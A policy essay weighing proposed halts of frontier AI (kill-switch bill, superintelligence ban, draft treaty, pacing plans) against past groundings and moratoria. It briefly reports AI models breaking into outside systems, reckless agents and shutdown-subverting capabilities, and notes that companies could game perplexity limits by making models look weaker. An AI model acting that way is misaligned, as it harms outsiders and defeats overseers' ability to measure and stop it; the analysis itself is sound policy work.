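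Lieu's supporters can reply that the government has already shown it will stop a model without such a law and with fewer checks, which is a good argument for a statute. But the bill would leave the export-control power in place, so an administration that could not prove an incident could still send another letter like the one in June. The bill's protections would be much more effective if Congress barred the use of export controls for domestic shutdowns and required an independent technical body to confirm the incident within a few days.

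TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises businesses' concern that losing a model they depend on would disrupt their work. The bill's milder measures would partly address this, especially moving customers to an earlier version, as Anthropic could do in June when Opus 4.8 stayed available. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that customers in high-stakes markets will prefer developers who can shut down their agents.

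The drafting is weaker than these replies suggest. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the emergency clause requires a shutdown to be proportionate only to the incident. A proportionate shutdown could therefore still do more harm than it prevented, for example if hospitals relied on the model. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Adding a similar requirement to the emergency clause would largely meet the objection.

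The hardest objection to answer is that the bill would give companies a reason to hide incidents, because a report could lead to an order against their own product. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a model. An 18-day shutdown would cost it about $490 million in revenue. If it concealed the incident, fines of $2 million a day would take about eight months to reach that sum, and it would pay them only if somebody found out. Because the 15-day period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, the company also has a reason not to look closely.

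Some provisions have the opposite effect. Voluntary disclosure can reduce a fine, and most incidents would call for a much milder response than a full shutdown. Other jurisdictions have better reporting rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

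Shorter deadlines would not help if a company preferred to stay silent. Congress could tie the fine for concealment to the revenue a company earned while it hid the incident. It could also promise that a company that reported promptly would face a full shutdown only if milder measures could not contain the danger. Inspectors would still have to look for unreported incidents. The shutdown power would depend heavily on a separate bill that Lieu is drafting on testing, auditing and disclosure, because the Secretary cannot respond to an incident that a company has hidden.

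## Proposals to pause or ban a whole class of models

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government stop a model that had caused an incident, but not rival models with the same fault. Legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed wider halts that would apply to every developer of advanced AI or a large group of them.

### The case for acting on every developer

Supporters of a wide halt think the leading models are alike in the ways that matter. The companies train them by similar methods and reward them for finishing difficult tasks, so when one company's model attacks outsiders, the others have reason to worry about their own. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

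Supporters also doubt that anyone could contain more capable agents so easily, and AI is now speeding up its own development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, the research group that helped investigate the break-in, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a more capable successor. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compared the result to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". If Gao is right, waiting for an accident before acting would be reckless.

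The remaining argument is about competition. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gets 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A fine of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company. But if inspectors would catch only a quarter of violations, the fine would have to exceed 4.

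These numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that the companies would prefer to slow down together. Some evidence suggests they would. In June, Scientific American quoted someone who predicted that Elon Musk would never slow down, yet he was one of the rivals who backed Amodei's September essay. Backing an essay is easier than slowing down, though, and a rule would have to bind every serious competitor, including those in China.

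### The 2023 letter and its successors

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published the best-known call for a pause in March 2023. It demanded that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model (quoted in a draft U.S. Senate bill, 2026). The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

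No leading laboratory paused. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company less than four months later. The letter's definition would also have been hard to enforce. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have told which new models used more.

In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. This would be an open-ended ban on something nobody had yet built, whereas the institute had earlier asked for a short pause on the next generation of models.

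### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and begun reviewing models.

The summary by Sanders and Casar counts AI as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The definition also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. The agency would supervise the destruction of any such system and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, from other models. A company that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution,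 and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The sponsors' summary does not define "advanced AI development", although the pause would affect companies long before the ban did. It also sets no deadline for the agency. If Congress were slow to fund the agency or the Senate were slow to confirm its head, the pause could last for years without anyone deciding that it should.

Casar has since turned to a narrower idea, a ban on recursive self-improvement. He wants the next Congress to make it a priority, according to the magazine Reason in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The timing may help him. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that Democrats will control the House, where their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

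A ban on AI building its successors would leave existing products on sale. But every leading company already uses AI to help build new models, so the law would have to specify how much help to allow. A rule against models that design and train their successors without human direction might stop very little today, while a rule against any AI assistance would stop most of the industry's research.

### A draft treaty

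*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that could bind Chinese companies, which a national law could not. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed, and would require monitoring of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to check. People could keep using existing models, and the restrictions would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

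The limit is strict enough to stop companies from repeating a training run that OpenAI finished in 2022. The drafters chose to limit computing power because inspectors can count chips, whereas they can test a model's capabilities only after it has been trained. The drafters accept that better training methods could weaken the limit, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

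### What the companies and their employees propose

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but does not ask for a halt. It argues that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the tools do not yet exist.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back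 their products.

In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. The proposed wait is perhaps 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic itself will try only 14 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). For pacing, Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has also improved, because this would give companies a reason to invest in safety. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,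 decide when a pause is warranted.

Anthropic has also imposed a training delay on itself, which runs from November to January and will last longer if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then. Separately, it stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Nolan adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which may matter more than the dates of the delay.

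On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an outside body judges them and is willing to refuse permission to go further.

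### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability needs a measure of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

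perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

Measuring perplexity takes few resources and gives a single number, which tends to fall smoothly as developers use more data and computing. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

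The objection about gaming is especially serious for a limit, because a company would want its model to look worse than it is, and making a model predict text badly is easy. On an ordinary benchmark, a company has to build a better model to raise its score honestly. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or running a business without improving its text prediction at all, and it may have contributed to the recklessness of OpenAI's agents. A limit based on perplexity could therefore push companies towards reinforcement learning, the kind of training that most needs watching. Perplexity might still work as one measure among several, along with tests of hacking and of independent research.

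### What would start and end each halt

| Proposal | What stops | Which models | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training | More powerful than GPT-4 | Agreement, or a government order | At least six months pass |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Development and use | Superintelligent AI | The law takes effect | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development | "Advanced" AI | The law takes effect | The new agency has rules and reviews in place |
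| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | Any model used for it | The law takes effect | Presumably nothing |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Above 10²⁴ operations | The treaty takes effect | Development becomes safe enough |
| Employees' petition | Nothing yet | Models that automate AI research | A later decision | A later decision |
| Amodei's thresholds | Training or deployment | Past a set capability | Safety lags behind capability | Safety catches up |
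| Amodei's waiting period | Use in AI research | A company's newest model, if much more powerful | Training finishes | 60 to 90 days pass |
| Anthropic's training delay | First stage of training | Its next model | The company's own decision | January, if safety work is good enough |
| Anthropic's release halt | General release | Its new frontier models | Misuse filters fall short | The filters improve |
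| OpenAI's limits | Further progress | At an agreed level of ability | A model reaches that level | Proof of adequate safeguards |

None of these halts would start automatically after an accident, and most would apply even without one. Under Amodei's thresholds or OpenAI's limits, an accident could be evidence that safeguards had failed, and an official with the power to order a pause would probably order one after a disaster. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders announced his bill, he cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to pass it, not as a condition for applying it.

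Most people who favour wide halts reject waiting for damage. Acting early could prevent the first disaster, whereas a moratorium imposed afterwards can prevent only the next one. But without an accident to investigate, legislators do not know which fault to look for, so they have to define the class by computing power or general ability, which are rough guides to danger. A government that waited could define the class more precisely if it took the time to find the cause of the damage.

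The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several petition signers who had reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked response to a crisis. His reasoning is a good argument for writing the rules of an emergency halt in advance, including its scope and end date, even for someone who hopes nobody will ever use them.

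### How much time a halt would gain

Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain very little time by itself. In a response to Amodei's November essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length. The effect is small because Anthropic is only one company and its smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

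This estimate comes from a model and could easily be several times too high or too low, but even ten times the estimate would be less than a month. Anthropic delayed its AI model to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and the delay could do both without slowing the rest of the industry. But the delay is not an example of a halt that reduces the danger from a whole class of models.

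Compulsory waits would achieve more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's speed limit using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the best existing model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, more than twice the modelled delay.

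Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". If the effect kept growing at the same rate as between the two results, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months after every new model. Häggström compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. The comparison assumes there is a cliff nearby, which people dispute, but the modelling supports Häggström's complaint that the 14-day wait is far too short for Amodei's own aim.

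### How anyone could check

A wide halt would collapse if companies suspected each other of cheating. Even Anthropic's voluntary delay was questioned by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, who asked whether the company had simply finished one round of early training and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Evaluators inside the company could check this, but outsiders cannot tell from an essay. Johnson reports that staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have much the same access to Anthropic's models as employees do. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

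Evaluators can watch only the companies that let them in. To detect a secret project, a government or an international body would also need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are being used for. The draft treaty would require owners to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were standard chips for AI training in 2023, into monitored facilities. At 40 per cent efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so smaller groups pose little threat.

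A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could reach the limit in about seven hours. Monthly inspections would almost certainly miss this, so monitoring would have to be continuous, through either equipment on the chips or staff on site. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because in both cases the chips spend most of their time running a model. The White House's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand suggests that governments cannot yet keep track of chips even when they try.

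Agreement on a limit could come quickly after a disaster, but building the means to check compliance would take much longer. This is the strongest reason to support the petition's request, even for people who oppose a moratorium now.

### The administration's objections

President Trump regards regulation as a handicap in the race to lead in AI. In an executive order in December 2025, he argued that American companies must be free of burdensome rules for the country to win. In October 2025, his adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would favour it.

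The administration's later conduct weakens this position. In June it stopped two of Anthropic's models within a day, and in September it signed an accord with six AI companies. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials evidently accept that some models need restraint, and companies could plan for a written rule more easily than for another sudden order. Trump's supporters can reply that the June order lasted 18 days, whereas a federal agency with the power to pause development might keep using it long after the emergency ended. An automatic end date that only a vote of Congress could extend would largely answer that objection.

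### Competition with China

The most common objection is that China would carry on while America stopped. Amodei himself raises it against a full pause, arguing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a purely American halt of a year or two would use up the whole lead. The modelled delay from a 60-day waiting rule is about four months, which is shorter than the lead Amodei estimates but longer than the 64 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed on a general index in November.

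Supporters of a slowdown reply that tighter controls on chips would lengthen the American lead over China, and that slower progress by American developers would leave Chinese developers less to copy. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three bills that would tighten chip controls.

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China would last, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway,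 he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

The disagreement is mostly about how much time safety research needs, and nobody has good evidence on that. Lifland's plan also has a tactical weakness, because a country that has already stopped has less to offer in a negotiation, and China might prolong the talks while it caught up. A short pause with a fixed end date would reduce that risk. Tighter chip controls might also help, although they could make China less willing to sign an agreement.

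### Whether a halt would protect the leading companies

Anthropic asked its rivals to slow down shortly before its shares went on sale. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was winning the race at the time and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. When Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, the shares rose 15.9 per cent in a day, according to ABC News. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious sacrifice, but it may have had other causes. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption.

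The form of a halt determines whether it favours the leading companies. A freeze on all training preserves their lead, and expensive tests and licences are hardest on small companies. A cap on capability weakens the leader's position, because it has to stop while the others catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unwise to propose one. Karpf's objection is to letting the industry regulate itself, and he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. His objection supports giving the decision to a public body, which Amodei's November proposal partly does.

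Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly dissented two days before the September essay. Nvidia sells the chips that a halt on training would leave idle, so commercial interest counts against both sides.

### Whether the definitions cover today's models

The Reason article argues that the Sanders and Casar bill would make today's AI illegal. Besides superintelligence, the bill would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Its main definition is also vague. It does not require a system to beat the best experts, and current models match or exceed most people at a broad range of mental tasks. A prosecutor could argue that a model already on sale qualifies, or that someone could "easily" modify it to qualify. With 20 years in prison at stake, cautious companies would withdraw products the bill was not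 meant to ban.

A supporter could reply that a court would read the definition in light of the bill's purpose, and that the new agency would clarify it. Some supporters would also be glad to cover today's most capable models, since several have already broken into real systems. But a permanent ban with criminal penalties should not rely on a vague definition, because a company that guesses wrongly cannot apply to have the ban lifted. A rougher definition is acceptable for a temporary pause if the pause ends on a known date and a company can ask the regulator beforehand whether its model is covered.

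## Earlier halts of a whole class after one failure

Governments have stopped whole classes of aircraft, oil rigs and share trades after a disaster, usually before anyone knew exactly what had gone wrong. Those halts are over, so we can compare what officials feared with what investigators and economists later found.

### Aircraft and the type certificate

Aviation regulators rarely have to argue about which aircraft are comparable. Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate lists the models it covers, and every aircraft of those models must match the approved design. If the design proves dangerous, the FAA can look up which models share it and find each aircraft's owner in a register.

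On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing while taking off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The FAA ordered inspections within three days and soon extended them. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that the agency's head, Langhorne Bond, then grounded only the DC-10s that airlines had serviced using a short cut involving a forklift. A passengers' association sued to have every DC-10 grounded. A federal judge agreed, reasoning that passengers risked irreparable damage while "all the airlines lose is money".

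On 5 June inspectors found cracks that seemed unrelated to the forklift, which pointed to a design fault, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The next day Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate, grounding 138 aircraft at eight US airlines. All but one of the foreign airlines that flew DC-10s voluntarily grounded theirs too.

The suspicion about the cracks was wrong. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* explains that the manufacturer's manual called for removing the engine before the pylon. American saved time by removing both together on a forklift, which could not move precisely enough, and a slight misalignment cracked the part that later failed. Continental Airlines had devised a similar method and broken the same part twice in the winter before the crash, but repaired it without telling the manufacturer or the FAA. After the crash, inspectors found nine more cracked mounts, and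 investigators traced the cracks at both airlines to the forklift.

The other six US airlines therefore could not fly their DC-10s for 37 days, largely because of a short cut taken elsewhere. Time estimated the airlines' losses at about $5 million a day, which comes to $185 million over the period. With hindsight, Bond's narrower grounding had covered most of the immediate danger.

But the rest of the grounding was useful. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), by the board that investigates US air crashes, concludes that bad maintenance started the accident and that design weaknesses contributed to it. The engine cut hydraulic lines as it tore away, so panels that give the wing extra lift at low speed retracted on the left side only. The left wing stalled, and the stall warning system had lost power when the engine came off. Every DC-10 had these weaknesses. When the FAA restored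 the certificate on 13 July, it required repeated pylon inspections and a better stall warning, and it forbade airlines to install an engine and pylon as one unit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a fault in its design. A software function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, it could push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

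A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA told airlines to have their pilots follow a revised procedure if the nose kept dropping, and told Boeing to work on the software. An internal FAA analysis from that period, which Congress made public in December 2019, estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

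WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports that some 40 countries had already barred the aircraft when the United States grounded it on 13 March 2019. The FAA had waited for evidence that the two crashes were connected, which came from satellite tracking data and from wreckage showing how the pilots had set up the aircraft. Even then, the FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), mentions only "the possibility of a shared cause".

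The order covered two models because they had "nearly identical design features". Older 737s, which Boeing built under the same type certificate, kept flying because they lacked MCAS. Officials could therefore get an exact list of candidates from the certificate and use the suspected fault to decide which ones to ground. The order let aircraft already in the air land as planned and allowed flights without passengers for testing and repairs.

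The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. The FAA's review (2020) identified seven safety issues that Boeing had to resolve. The new software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots and test the sensors on each aircraft. More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. European regulators did their own review of the design and published it two months after the FAA's.

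Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the 737 MAX grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, and by the end it had 450 finished jets that it could not deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). The halt achieved its aim, since MCAS has not caused another crash, but it did not rule out other faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that secured it, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks.

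A regulator can issue a type certificate without understanding what it has certified. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) describes an official inquiry into why the FAA had missed the flaw in the aircraft's MCAS. Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system and said it would rarely activate, so the agency's engineers did not examine it closely.

### Faults in maintenance and faults in design

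The difference between 37 days and 20 months comes mostly from the kind of fault. A maintenance fault affects only the aircraft that were serviced badly, so an inspector can clear the others one at a time, whereas a design fault affects every aircraft of the type, and none can be cleared until the manufacturer has changed the design and the regulator has checked the change. Officials may not know which kind of fault they face when they have to decide. In 1979 they suspected the design, but the main cause was maintenance. After the Lion Air crash they relied on a pilot procedure when the aircraft needed new software.

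The FAA faced the same difficulty after a UPS freighter, an MD-11, lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville on 4 November 2025. Fifteen people died. The FAA did not yet know the cause when it grounded the MD-11 four days later, or when it extended the order within another week to the DC-10 and the related MD-10 because their pylons were similar. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) puts the number of US aircraft affected at 167 and gives the agency's test, which is whether the unsafe condition "is likely to exist or develop" in others of the same type design.

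The suspect part is a bearing inside the pylon. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing had recommended closer inspections years earlier but had wrongly judged that its failure would not endanger the aircraft. The final report on the crash may not appear until early 2027. FedEx had nevertheless put its MD-11s back into service by June 2026, according to a headline linked from *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026). Regulators can evidently end a halt before investigators have finished if inspectors can check the suspect part on each aircraft.

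### The moratorium on deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. On 28 May, while the well was still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order stopped work at 33 wells and froze new permits. Wells already producing oil could continue, and BP could keep drilling relief wells to stop the leak.

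Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued, and other firms joined the suit. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, and *Order and Reasons* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010) sets out his reasoning. US law lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", and an agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Feldman had to decide whether Salazar had explained why one failure justified stopping everyone, not whether deepwater drilling was safe.

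Feldman thought the moratorium on deepwater drilling was unjustified. The department's safety report covered BP and the Deepwater Horizon but contained no analysis of the danger at the other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. Feldman asked, "If some drilling equipment parts are flawed, is it rational to say all are?" He wrote that the moratorium seemed to rest on the assumption that every company drilling in deep water was an imminent danger because one rig had failed, for reasons not yet fully known.

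The government had also defined the class inconsistently. The report discussed the greater difficulty of drilling at depths over 1,000 feet, but the order applied to depths over 500 feet. The government pointed out that rigs have to float at depths over 500 feet, which is a real difference, but the report had not used it to justify the limit. The report also implied that experts from the National Academy of Engineering had endorsed its recommendations. Several of these experts protested that officials had added the blanket moratorium after the experts' review, and said they disagreed with it.

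Feldman further objected that Salazar had apparently not considered any alternative, such as suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules. This may be the most important part of the ruling for other technologies, because the government did have some evidence of a shared weakness. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well, and as a last resort its shear rams are supposed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. In one study, the rams on three of six rigs failed to cut their samples at a given pressure. In a later one, 7.5 per cent of 214 pipe samples did not shear below that pressure. If those rates had applied to the 33 suspended wells, between two and 17 of them would have had unreliable rams. Those rates are alarming, but they are a better argument for testing every rig's rams than for keeping all the rigs idle for six months regardless of the results.

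Feldman's comparison with aircraft is less convincing. He asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was, but in 1979 the FAA had decided that all aircraft of the same type might be. David Guest, a lawyer for an environmental group on the other side, argued in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it found the cause. But unlike 747s, the 33 wells did not share a certified design. They had different operators, crews and equipment, so Guest needed evidence of what they had in common.

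### What the government did after it lost

Salazar issued a second moratorium on 12 July. It defined the class by the type of rig and blowout preventer instead of by depth, but in practice it stopped nearly the same rigs. Officials explained this one much more fully, arguing that the industry could not contain another deepwater blowout and that the ships and equipment for cleaning up a spill were all in use in the Gulf. The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, then declined to rule on whether Feldman had been right about the first moratorium, because the government had withdrawn it.

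Feldman regarded the second order as defiance and held the department in contempt in February 2011, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). The appeals court reversed the contempt finding in November 2012, holding that the new moratorium had not violated his order. The government had therefore kept most of its halt by explaining it better, but it did not learn for more than two years that this was lawful.

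Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October 2010, after about four and a half months and about seven weeks ahead of schedule. To resume drilling, companies had to meet new rules on well design and blowout preventers, and show that they could contain a blowout. Few could do so at first, and the government did not approve the first comparable new well until 28 February 2011, so the halt lasted nine months in practice.

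The drilling moratorium did less economic harm than its opponents had feared. An early government estimate was that about 23,000 people might lose their jobs, but a federal study in September 2010 put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000. In January 2011 the president's commission on the spill concluded that the root causes were "systemic" and might well recur without major reform, partly because the contractors involved worked for much of the industry. These findings supported Salazar's guess about a shared cause, which he had made on weaker evidence. The Gulf has not had another spill on that scale, though the new rules probably did more to prevent one than the months-long halt.

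An AI regulator that ordered a moratorium under a general safety law could expect a similar lawsuit. It would need to show why other companies' models were likely to have the same fault, use one definition of the class throughout, and explain why testing each model was not enough. Congress would not have to meet these particular requirements if it passed a moratorium itself.

### The ban on short selling

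Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, regulators feared that short sellers would drive other banks' share prices so low that lenders and depositors would panic. On 19 September the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned most short sales of shares in about 800 financial companies. The SEC was trying to stop a kind of trade that is normally legal and useful, and unlike the FAA, it had no particular defect to look for.

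The list soon grew to nearly 1,000 companies because the SEC let stock exchanges add to it. It came to include General Electric and General Motors, which had large lending businesses but were not mainly banks. The ban ended on 8 October, after 14 trading days. Its end depended on Congress passing a rescue plan for the banks and did not require anyone to show that short selling had become safe.

The ban reduced short selling by about 77 per cent in the largest companies affected, according to *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013). But those companies' shares also became harder to trade. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, each trade moved the price further, and prices swung more within the day. A 2012 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, by Battalio, Mehran and Schultz, estimated the extra cost to investors in shares and options at more than $1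 billion.

Many traders sell short for reasons other than betting on a collapse. Dealers, for example, do it to supply a buyer when they have no shares in stock, or to offset the risk of an option they have sold. The SEC exempted some of this business from its ban on short selling, but the rules were confusing and changed during the ban. Circuit breakers stop everyone from trading for a few minutes, whereas the ban shut out one group of traders for weeks.

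The ban's effect on prices is harder to determine. The S&P 500 index fell by about 22 per cent between the close on 19 September and the close on 8 October, and financial shares fell sharply too. They might have fallen further without the ban. The government announced its plan to buy the banks' bad assets on the day the ban began, and bank shares jumped. Boehmer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking at companies added to the list later. Those companies' shares did not get a similar lift, which suggests that the rescue plan caused most of the jump.

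Harris, Namvar and Phillips (2013) disagree. They used the prices of unbanned shares to estimate what the banned ones would have been worth, and concluded that the ban raised prices by 10 to 12 per cent. But the effect disappeared about two weeks after the ban ended, so even on this more favourable reading the banks got only a few weeks of support. They also estimated that buyers at the inflated prices overpaid sellers by $2.3 billion to $4.9 billion.

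Beber and Pagano (2013) compared 30 countries, some with no short-selling ban and others with bans that started and ended at different times. They found that the bans made shares harder to trade and prices slower to reflect bad news. The bans also failed to support prices, except possibly those of US financial shares. Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC during the US ban, said at the end of 2008 that, knowing what it then knew, the commission would not impose the ban again.

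There is strong evidence that the ban did harm, but only weak evidence that it had lasting benefits. A defender could fairly argue that the ban was meant to prevent a panic, and that studies of share prices cannot measure a panic that did not happen, but the same argument could be made for any emergency ban.

### What carries over to AI models

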